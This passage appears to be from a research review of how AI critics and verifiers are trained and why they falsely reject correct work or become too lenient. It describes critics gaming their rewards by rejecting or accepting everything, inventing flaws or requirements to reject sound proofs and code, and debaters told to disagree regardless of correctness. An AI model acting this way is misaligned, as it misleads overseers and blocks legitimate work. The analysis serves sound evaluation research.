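One of two plausible explanations is the threshold rule. Since answering "correct" always earns the same reward, trying to prove a bug is worthwhile when the chance of a bug is above 1 divided by the ratio, or 33% at a ratio of 3. Half the programs were buggy, so at that ratio a model that could not tell buggy programs from correct ones would do best by calling every program buggy. At a ratio of 2, both answers would have the same expected reward.

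Bottman and Oblomkov instead emphasise how training on one program affects answers about others. When a model learns to answer "buggy" on a buggy program, it also becomes more likely to call a correct program buggy. Using measurements of the models before training, they predicted that this spillover would start to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2. Both explanations predict a change at or just above a ratio of 2, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

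The results also come from a single run per model at each ratio, and the models were still changing. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the Qwen model called correct fell to 13% within 40 steps and then recovered to 45%, so longer training might have reduced the harm.

In another run, closer to a fully one-sided critic, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. The model could still get a reward for answering "correct", but never for recognising a correct program, because it saw none. After 10 steps it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training also included correct programs. By step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct. This is only one run with a small model, but it suggests a critic can lose the ability to approve anything if it never sees correct work in training.

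### Rewarding a critic for matching human criticism

A reward can also depend on the content of a critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that criticise two answers and pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking correctly, which it can do by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked the better answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%.

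Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded critiques for their similarity to human ones. One measure they considered was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. In a check on 49 critiques scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall correctly identified whether a critique was good in 46 cases. F1, which also takes into account how many of the model's points matched the human's, was correct in 42.

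But when the reward was recall, the model learned to write excessive critiques, and its benchmark results fell while its training reward rose. This is the b = 0 case, because an extra criticism could raise the model's score but never lower it. Wang and colleagues used F1 instead. Their experiment concerns choices between two answers, so it does not measure how often a critic rejects sound work.

### When "no problem" is the easier answer

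Rewards can also make a critic too lenient. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, a ratio of 0.95 meant that answering "correct" was rewarded slightly more than trying to prove a bug. Both code models then almost entirely stopped reporting bugs, and by the end they flagged at most 3% of buggy programs.

Several projects on security flaws had a similar problem. *VULPO* (2025) describes a test that rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for naming the correct type of vulnerability. Naming the type is much harder than recognising that code is safe, and the model learned to call all code safe. *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports the same shortcut. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a model that earned less for flagging vulnerable code but naming the wrong type became much more likely to call vulnerable code safe.

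For example, suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to some code being vulnerable, but would name the right type of vulnerability only half the time. Flagging the code then has a 30% chance of earning the full reward, while calling it safe has a 40% chance. The model does better by calling the code safe, even though it rates the code as probably vulnerable.

More reward for criticism can improve a critic that is too lenient. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved mathematical problems and judged its own answers. After training on examples alone, it called only 4% of its answers wrong. After reinforcement learning that included a reward for its critiques, it called 21% wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 29%. A score that combines performance on correct and incorrect answers was 56.1% with that reward, compared with 34.3% after reinforcement learning without it.

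*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) tested an extra reward for spotting incorrect statements and a penalty for missing them. Of the three reward schemes it compared, only the one with this addition consistently beat a model trained without reinforcement learning. The gain probably didn't come only from flagging sentences more readily, because one of the two measures, an F1 score for spotting incorrect sentences, accounts for false alarms.

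A reward can also favour neither attacking nor supporting a solution. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic could do either to another model's solution, and was rewarded for attacking incorrect solutions and supporting correct ones. It learned to tell the two apart reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on convincing another model of the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

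## Which training methods stop critics from inventing flaws?

The most direct method is to check a critic's reasons as well as its verdict during training. When the AI company DeepSeek did this with a critic of mathematical proofs, the rated quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, but its scores for the proofs became no more accurate. Checking reasons may also do little to stop a critic from rejecting correct work. In an experiment that measured false rejections after each change to the training, adding correct proofs to the data reduced them far more than checking reasons did.

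### A full reward for an invented flaw

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 means it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the critic to match them. The reward was

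format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it does not.

A critic can earn this reward by recognising a correct proof, so the reward is not one-sided. But the problems the critic lists do not affect the reward. Shao and colleagues point out that a critic can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing problems that do not exist.

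Models often reject faulty proofs for bad reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation.

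DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification. A second model, the meta-verifier, rates the critic's analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic's original reward is multiplied by this rating. The rating is 0 if every reported problem is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all the problems are valid, or the critic reports none, the rating is 1, unless the analysis contains misstatements or the critic's score doesn't fit the problems found, in which case it is 0.5.

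A proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even might read: "Call the numbers 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even." The algebra is right, but using the same k for both numbers assumes they are equal. An expert might score this proof 0.

| Problem the critic reports | Critic's score | Old reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof assumes the numbers are equal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
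| 4k + 2 does not equal 2(2k + 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has a rating of 1 because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept a report of no problems even when the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification penalises invented flaws, but missed flaws can lower the reward only through the score, so a critic that names one fatal flaw and overlooks three others still earns the full reward.

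The new reward also gives nothing to a critic that invents a small gap in a correct proof and scores it 0.5. Under the old reward, that critic received half the reward, and only a critic that scored the proof 0 received nothing.

### What meta-verification changed

DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier by having mathematicians rate analyses written by the first version of the critic and rewarding the model for matching their ratings. It then trained an improved critic with the new reward. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation.

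Those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and DeepSeek had trained the critic to raise them, so some of the gain could come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more truthful. Shao and colleagues also do not report a false-rejection rate, and accuracy could have stayed the same because the critic raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

There is some reason to expect such a shift, because meta-verification gives a critic that is poor at locating flaws the same incentive to be lenient as the vulnerability detectors that learned to call code safe. If a critic must choose between scores of 0 and 1 and could name the real flaw only half the time, rejecting earns more expected reward only when a fatal flaw is more than 67% likely, up from 50% without meta-verification.

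DeepSeek also used meta-verification on a model that writes proofs and evaluates its own work. When prompted to do both at once, the model had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The combined reward gives the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-evaluation's score a weight of 0.24. A fatally flawed proof therefore earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes the flaw, and nothing if it rates the proof as correct.

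### Checking a marked region instead of an explanation

A meta-verifier can make mistakes, and running it slows training. For images, a simple rule can do some of the same checking. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to decide whether an image matches its prompt. A critic that answered no had to justify its answer with either a written explanation or a box around the faulty region. A small language model compared each explanation with a reference explanation. A formula scored each box by dividing the area it shared with a reference box by the total area the two boxes covered.

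The two kinds of justification led to almost the same accuracy. On ViVerBench, a test of such judgements, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations. A second model rose from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations. Each box took 0.021 milliseconds to check, compared with 20.2 for each explanation, and using boxes made each training step about a fifth shorter.

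Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes are better than explanations and inherently prevent the critic from exploiting the reward. Their results show an advantage only in cost, and the experiment did not test whether boxes prevent exploitation. A box shows where a fault is but not what it is. If the prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a critic could draw a box around the cup because it wrongly judged the handle to be missing, and still earn the full reward.

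The same study compared two ways of combining the rewards. In coupled training, a box on a faulty image earns a reward only if the critic has correctly said that the image doesn't match. In separate training, the critic learns verdicts from all the images, half of which are correct, and learns to draw boxes from extra copies of the faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that coupling weakens the training signal for boxes, because a wrong verdict on a faulty image removes it. Separate training scored higher, but only by 0.009 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.007 for the other model. In theory, coupling does the most harm when verdicts are rarely right, but both models started with about 65% of verdicts right.

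Separation also partly reopens DeepSeek's loophole, because a correct verdict on a faulty image earns its full reward even if the critic would have drawn the box in the wrong place. Both versions penalise the critic for rejecting a correct image, but the study doesn't separately report how often this happens.

### Correct work in the training data

Kong and colleagues did measure false rejection. They trained an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to judge proofs, and tested it after each change on 94 proofs kept out of training. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier could check the critic's reasons by comparing each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof. Each row of the table builds on the one above. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

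| Training | Correct proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 51.6% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 34.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward also depends on the reasons | 33.9% | 72.1% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More annotated proofs, mostly faulty | 43.2% | 79.8% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| More correct proofs | 18.6% | 77.0% | 1.63 | 0.08 |

Checking the reasons helped the critic catch more faulty proofs but barely changed how often it rejected correct ones. The extra faulty proofs made it more likely to object but no better at telling faulty proofs from correct ones. Adding correct proofs then cut the rate of false rejections by more than half, and the critic still rejected nearly as many faulty proofs as before.

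Kong and colleagues obtained the correct proofs by having models repair faulty ones using the experts' suggestions. They kept about 1,200 repairs that strong models accepted and added them to about 2,000 expert annotations. The test set has only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The result shows that the critic can judge new proofs, but not that it can judge proofs of new problems.

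Training on too little correct work can even make a critic reject everything. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called Mirror-Verifier to judge solutions to mathematical problems. It earned a reward for each correct verdict, whatever its reasons. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the critic soon tended to label every solution "False" (incorrect), including the correct ones.

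Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking. A critic that always answers "False" is right 75% of the time on this data, and learning to discriminate might improve on that only slightly. For example, a critic that could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions with a d′ of 1 would be right about 78% of the time at the best possible threshold, a gain of only three points, and it would still reject 73% of correct solutions.

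The collapse did not occur when Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. With this balance, a critic that rejects everything is right only half the time, while a critic with a d′ of 1 can be right 69% of the time. *CoVerRL* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same 1:1 balance.

Balance does not stop Mirror-Verifier from inventing flaws in solutions that really are wrong. Before reinforcement learning, it learned from critiques written by a small model that could see the reference solution. Yang and colleagues kept only critiques with the right verdict, but when people checked small samples, 20% to 23% of the critiques still had inaccurate content. The later reward did nothing to correct such reasoning. The paper reports overall accuracy and F1 for the critic's verdicts, but not its false-rejection rate.

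A critic can also drift towards accepting everything. According to *ProofVerifier* (2026), critics of proofs are often permissive when training begins, and some of their short, superficial acceptances happen to be right. A common training algorithm reinforces these short responses disproportionately, so the critic learns to accept proofs instead of diagnosing them. *ProofVerifier* adjusts the weight of each response according to its length. Training on the right mix of correct and faulty work may therefore not be enough.

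### Keeping invented flaws out of the labels

A critic can also learn to invent flaws from training examples that contain invented flaws. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced their training examples by having one model check every step of a solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each step. In a blind comparison on 788 steps, these majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

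Rahman and colleagues got the best results by voting on each step. Giving the checking model the correct final answer helped less. If a solution's final answer was wrong, the model tended to mark sound steps as incorrect too, which put invented flaws into the labels. Having the model review its own checks for missed mistakes and wrongly flagged steps worked better than a single check, but not as well as voting.

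Critics trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for critics trained on single checks. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so a critic that rejects everything scores poorly, but the score alone doesn't give the false-rejection rate. The method filters out bad labels before training and does not penalise the critic for inventing a flaw afterwards.

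DeepSeek also used meta-verification to label proofs. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses gave it that score and most meta-verification checks confirmed the problems they cited. This procedure replaced human annotators in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. If the critic and the meta-verifier both mistake the same valid step for an error, the mistake could enter the training data.

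### Rewarding a critic when the revision works

Some developers give the critique to another model, which revises the work, and reward the critic if the revision is correct. They do not check the critique itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a critic of programs, in this way. The critic received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed its tests and 0 if it failed.

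If the program was correct to begin with, the critic gets a reward of 1 as long as the revision doesn't break it. An invented flaw therefore lowers the critic's reward only if the revising model breaks the program in response. If that model ignores the criticism or makes a harmless change, the critic gets the same reward as for saying the program was correct.

The training algorithm also compares several critiques of the same program. If every revision passes, the critiques all receive the same reward and the critic learns nothing. It therefore learns from a correct program only if at least one critique leads to a revision that breaks the program.

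On a set of difficult programming problems, 7.88% of the programs were correct before any criticism. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | Repaired, of all programs | Broken, of all programs | Broken, of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
| After imitating example critiques | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| After the revision reward | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |

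The reward increased repairs and reduced damage to correct programs, but the reduction in damage depended on which model made the revisions. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, revisions based on CTRL's critiques broke 2.55% of them, compared with 1.94% for revisions based on GPT-4o's own critiques, although CTRL's critiques also led to more repairs.

These figures measure damage, so they miss false rejections that cause no harm. Xie and colleagues score the critic's verdicts with F1, averaged over passing and failing programs. Most of the improvement came during imitation, before the critic received any reward for revisions. F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in that stage, when the example critiques drew on test results, and only to 69.1 with the revision reward.

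Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined this weakness by training critics of mathematical answers with three different rewards.

| Original answer → revised answer | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Extra weight on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

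The rewards for final correctness and for change give the same incentives, because under both, spoiling a correct answer loses one point relative to preserving it, and repairing a wrong answer gains one. The third reward, which puts extra weight on repairs, reduces the loss for spoiling a correct answer to 0.2. Suppose a critic's objections always repair wrong answers and always spoil correct ones. Under the first two rewards, it maximizes its expected reward by objecting when an answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Under the third, that threshold falls to about 17%.

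Critics rewarded for final correctness or for change did less damage to correct answers but did not become much better at getting wrong ones fixed. Critics trained with extra weight on repairs prompted more repairs but did not reduce the damage. Under each of the three rewards, the critics' verdicts became more accurate on one type of answer, correct or incorrect, and less accurate on the other. This suggests that the rewards mainly changed how readily the critics called an answer wrong.

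Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. The second rewarded it for a correct final answer and, to a lesser degree, for a correct verdict, and penalized it for drifting too far from the first-stage model. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a critic trained with CTRL's method. After revision, 48.6% of answers were correct, compared with 46.1% with the CTRL critic.

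Once the reward for verdicts was in place, the choice of revision reward had little effect on verdict accuracy, which was still 82.0% when the second stage put extra weight on repairs. Accuracy fell to 77.7% when that stage had neither the reward for verdicts nor the penalty for drift. Xi and colleagues plotted verdict accuracy during training, and it improved on both correct and incorrect answers, but their test results give only the combined figure. Their rewards also do not penalise an invented flaw if the verdict is right and the revision succeeds.

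Later methods address some of these gaps. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images. It rewards the critic for scoring correct answers high and wrong ones low, and treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral. The critic therefore earns nothing for feedback that needlessly criticizes a correct answer, whereas CTRL would give it the full reward if the answer stayed correct. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that receives the criticism, with different rewards for keeping a correct answer and for fixing a wrong one. This could limit the damage from false alarms, but it does not make the critic raise fewer of them.

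*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one, and adds a check of the critique itself. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The second condition is there because a strong model may reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique. This matters even more when the original answer was already correct, since the strong model can ignore an invented flaw and still give a correct answer.

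## Do critics told to disagree reject true statements?

Models usually disagree when explicitly told to, whether or not the other side is right. Pushing a model towards scepticism is milder, and in one small test the model then rejected none of eight true claims. In debates between models, strong disagreement has helped mainly on trick questions, where the first answer is usually wrong.

### What counts as contrarian

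A contrarian critic's assigned role is to object, whatever the evidence. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate to make their answers safer, includes a "devil" debater with this role. This debater is prompted to disagree with certain debaters "regardless of their correctness" and to keep opposing them even if they improve their answers.

Strict instructions tend to lower a critic's criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it objects. A strict critic still objects to faulty work more often than to correct work, and enough evidence can lead it to accept. A pure contrarian objects to both equally often, so its d′, which measures how well it tells them apart, is zero. It would still get a perfect score on a test that contained only false statements.

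Contrarianism also differs from reduced sycophancy, where a model is less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates the possibilities with simple arithmetic questions, in which a user states a belief about, for example, 18 − 12 and then asks for the answer.

| Model | Reply if the user believes it is 5 | Reply if the user believes it is 6 |
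|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5 | 6 |
| Not sycophantic | 6 | 6 |
| Contrarian | Anything but 5 | Anything but 6 |

A contrarian model can look honest when the user is wrong, so testers need to include true statements to find out whether a model has become contrarian.

### Steering a model towards scepticism

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) changed models' internal activity instead of their instructions. Other researchers had measured how a model's activity differs between playing a role and acting as an ordinary assistant. For the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate, Kelkar and colleagues added this difference, at a chosen strength, to one middle layer of the model while it answered.

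The first test of sycophancy used philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. Qwen 3 32B normally chose the user's answer 84% of the time. The sceptic role lowered this by 18 percentage points, the devil's advocate by 17 and the judge by 4. Gemma 2 27B normally chose the user's answer 60% of the time, and each role lowered this by about nine points.

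These drops could reflect less flattery or more contrarianism, so Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true factual claims and eight false ones. With the sceptic or judge role, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate role, it did so for seven of the true claims and six of the false ones. The other three responses were unclear rather than wrong, and only one was to a true claim, so there is little sign that the role made Qwen reject the truth.

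But 16 claims are too few to show much. A model that rejected one true claim in ten would get all eight true claims right 43% of the time, and one that rejected three in ten would do so 6% of the time. Some of the claims were very easy, such as one about whether water is an element. The grader was a single AI model that knew which role had produced each response, and 99 of the 144 saved responses in the full test were cut off at 500 characters.

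A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. A role called "Contrarian" reduced sycophancy in both models, but only when the researchers steered Gemma towards it and Qwen away from it. They did not test that role on factual claims. In Qwen, random changes of the same size affected the model's preference for the user's answer between a third and a half as much as the three critical roles did on average, so part of the reduction in sycophancy may have nothing to do with scepticism.

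A larger test suggests that models sometimes reject true information. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 cases in which a model first answered wrongly and a simulated user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". After training with the paper's method for reducing sycophancy, three models accepted 65%, 72% and 80% of these corrections. The paper warns that simply training models to distrust users can lead them to reject the truth. However, the models may have rejected these hesitant suggestions because they were confident in their original answers, so the refusals are not clear evidence of contrarianism.

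### Does the word "no" explain it?

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same, using two-option questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the five models leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

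A model that tends to answer "no" can seem contrarian if testers ask it only "Is this proof correct?", because it would reject too many proofs. The same model would accept too many when asked "Does this proof contain an error?" A contrarian model would reject the proof either way, so asking both questions would distinguish the two.

Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions allow a similar check. The first three columns of the table show how often each model rejected the statement in English, for example by treating the clause as void. The last column shows the share of "no" answers across the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A model that answered consistently would answer "no" 50% of the time, because it would say "no" to one question in each pair. All percentages are calculated from Braun's counts.

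| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% | 51% |

Four of the models leaned towards "yes" on this measure, and GPT-4o barely leaned either way. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question, which mean "valid", with "void" answers to the neutral question. Comparing answers with the same meaning shows that all five models rejected the statement more often under both wordings than under the neutral question. That looks more like a lean against the statement than towards the word "no". Part of it could also come from the neutral question, which always listed "valid" first and may have made that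 option more attractive.

Some of the extra rejections were correct. Moving from the neutral question to the plain yes-or-no question raised Llama 3.1 8B's correct rejections by 92% and its false rejections by only 12%. Gemma's correct rejections roughly doubled, but its false rejections more than quadrupled. Braun used only legal texts and one phrasing of each kind of question, so the size of the effect may differ for other texts or phrasings.

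### How much should debating models disagree?

Researchers have varied disagreement most directly in debates, where models read and answer one another's arguments. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) presents an early design in which one debater answers a question, a second is told to disagree, and a judge picks the final answer. GPT-3.5 answered 26% of trick arithmetic questions correctly on its own and 37% with debate.

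Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement, this time with models translating ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations, but telling the debaters to disagree on every point, which produced disagreement almost 99% of the time, did not give the best results. The researchers suggest that constant disagreement turns the debate into an attempt to win.

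In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested the same design on a wider range of questions. On average, the final answer was less accurate than the first debater's initial answer. They attribute this to the second debater contradicting correct answers as well as wrong ones. They then told debaters to agree with the others a set percentage of the time, from 0% to 100%. Choosing the best level improved the design's accuracy by about 15% on a set of 376 medical exam questions. On a larger medical set, a prompt asking for 90% agreement moved the design from worst to best among the tested methods. On trick arithmetic, however, more disagreement gave better results.

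A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a share a of first answers is correct and the second debater objects to every answer. If an objection corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − as.

Suppose r and s are both 20%, as they might be if the objections carried no information, so that debate corrects 20% of wrong first answers and makes 20% of correct ones wrong. If 26% of first answers are correct, accuracy rises by 9.6 percentage points. If 60% are correct, which is about GPT-3.5's accuracy alone on the larger medical set, it falls by 4 points. Objecting to every answer therefore raises accuracy only when first answers are more likely to be wrong than right, unless the judge or the other debater can tell good objections from bad ones.

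*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) varies how agreeable the debaters are. It uses eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker" whose goal is to please the other debaters, and tests every combination in two-model debates on commonsense questions.

| Debaters | Worst combination | No added prompt | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% |
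| Qwen and Llama | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% |

The Qwen pair did worst when both debaters were peacemakers, and the mixed pair did best when both were troublemakers. The "troublemaker" prompt told debaters to be accurate "even if it means disagreeing", which reduces flattery but doesn't require them to disagree, so these results are not evidence that contrarians help. Even the best combinations scored below Qwen answering alone (85.5%).

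Which debater resists agreeing also matters. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one stronger model in a debate with two copies of a weaker one. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence on the final answer and the group was less accurate. Prompting the stronger model, which was more likely to be right, to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy. The largest improvement came when the weaker models had no personality prompt.

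Hostility can do more harm than good when models have to work together. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, told every member of a team that it was, among other things, "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". On coding tasks, disagreements rose from at most 2% of classified remarks to around half for three of the four models, but the number of project milestones reached fell significantly only for Grok-3, from 14.4 to 10.9. On open-ended research tasks, the number of milestones fell for three models, most sharply for GPT-4o, from 10.5 to 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4 was unaffected. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that coding suffered less because code has to meet formal requirements however badly a team communicates. They also found that the insulting adjectives increased the harm, so disagreement alone would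 probably do less harm.

### Does assigned disagreement change anyone's mind?

Telling a model to disagree can change what it writes without changing the answers it gives. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), pairs of models discussed survey questions about political and social issues. At chosen points, one model received a private instruction to oppose the other's main conclusion. It always did so, although without the instruction it had strongly agreed 52% of the time at the same points.

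Models whose critics were forced to disagree argued back more but changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without forced disagreement, a difference of about four cases in 300. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less willing to fully endorse its earlier reasoning. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether changing an answer would have been a mistake. The agents that Mao and colleagues falsely blamed for a fault gave in far more often, perhaps because the accusation came with a practical problem to solve.

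Assigned disagreement has also worked less well than sincere dissent in experiments with people. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good solutions than a devil's advocate, whether or not participants knew the advocate's real opinion. An earlier experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), kept the arguments identical and changed only whether the dissenter seemed to believe them. According to Nemeth and colleagues, the devil's advocate in that experiment mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

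Disagreement, then, seems to affect people less when they know that the person disagreeing is playing a role. That cannot explain Qian's result, because the models that received the disagreement never saw the instruction to disagree.

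## Why do critics flag correct work, and does their confidence warn of it?

Critics flag correct work partly because they misapply technical rules or add requirements that nobody set. Many also lean towards rejection even without being told to look for faults. In Mahmud's test of hardware review, 12 models with a nearly neutral prompt rejected correct designs 325 times and missed only 59 bugs. Their stated confidence gave little warning of these false alarms. One model stated full confidence in at least 40 of its 44 rejections of correct designs.

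### The lean under a nearly neutral prompt

Mahmud's prompt includes one warning against trusting code too readily but no instruction to find faults, so the results should be close to each model's default behaviour. The table shows seven of the 12 models, with d′ and c calculated from their rates.

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
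| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The models with more false alarms were also worse at telling correct modules from buggy ones. That weakness could just as well have made them miss more bugs, but only Llama did. If GPT-4.1's threshold were at the midpoint, it would reject about 17% of correct modules and accept about 17% of buggy ones. Instead, it rejected more than half of the correct modules and accepted almost no buggy ones.

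The ratio of 325 to 59 would be less extreme with harder bugs. These modules had at most 134 lines, and when Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on patches to Django, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. The source of the bugs also affects how many reviewers miss. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from code-writing models with artificial bugs made by changing a single operator or value. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, while the false rejection rate hardly differed (22% and 21%). Twelve of the 325 false rejections were probably correct, because they were all of one module that every model rejected and that did not match its specification.

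### What the objections get wrong

Mahmud sorted 86 false rejections from five of the models. In 38, the model was wrong about technical details such as the width of numbers. Another 30 concerned timing or reset behaviour, and in these the model often applied requirements that were not in the specification. In 15, the model objected to legal but less familiar ways of writing the code, and in the other three it contradicted itself. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of the 86, so these proportions mostly reflect its errors.

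In one case, a correct Verilog module shifted a 4-bit number to the left and stored the result in 8 bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence, on the mistaken grounds that the shift would cut off the upper bits. In Verilog, the calculation takes its width from the destination, so no bits are lost.

Jin and Chen found that reviewers of ordinary software also invent requirements, and Farrag cites a 2024 study by Tong and Zhang in which a model judging code demanded unnecessary error handling. Most of these objections are false, as were most in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's hand audit, so telling a critic to ignore minor problems would not remove them.

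Mahmud also checked the reasons behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. Two models judged whether each explanation named the real defect, and a third settled disagreements. By their labels, about 94% named the real defect, 50 cited a nonexistent defect, and most of the rest were vague. A person checked those 50 and agreed with the label on 48.

GPT-4.1 rejected 67 of 114 correct modules, but it cited a false defect in only nine of the 112 buggy modules it caught. This may be because critics report the best objection they can find, which in faulty work is usually the real fault. When the work is correct, they can find only bad objections, and the criterion determines whether they raise one anyway.

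Llama 3.3 70B was much less reliable. It flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. Stronger models also sometimes flagged a buggy module for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that used the wrong kind of reset, but they objected to a language construct that is legal and didn't mention the reset.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In Mahmud's standard format, the model gives its verdict first and its reason second. Because a model writes its answer from start to finish, any reasoning after the verdict cannot change it. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. GPT-4.1 mini called a correct module buggy and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct."

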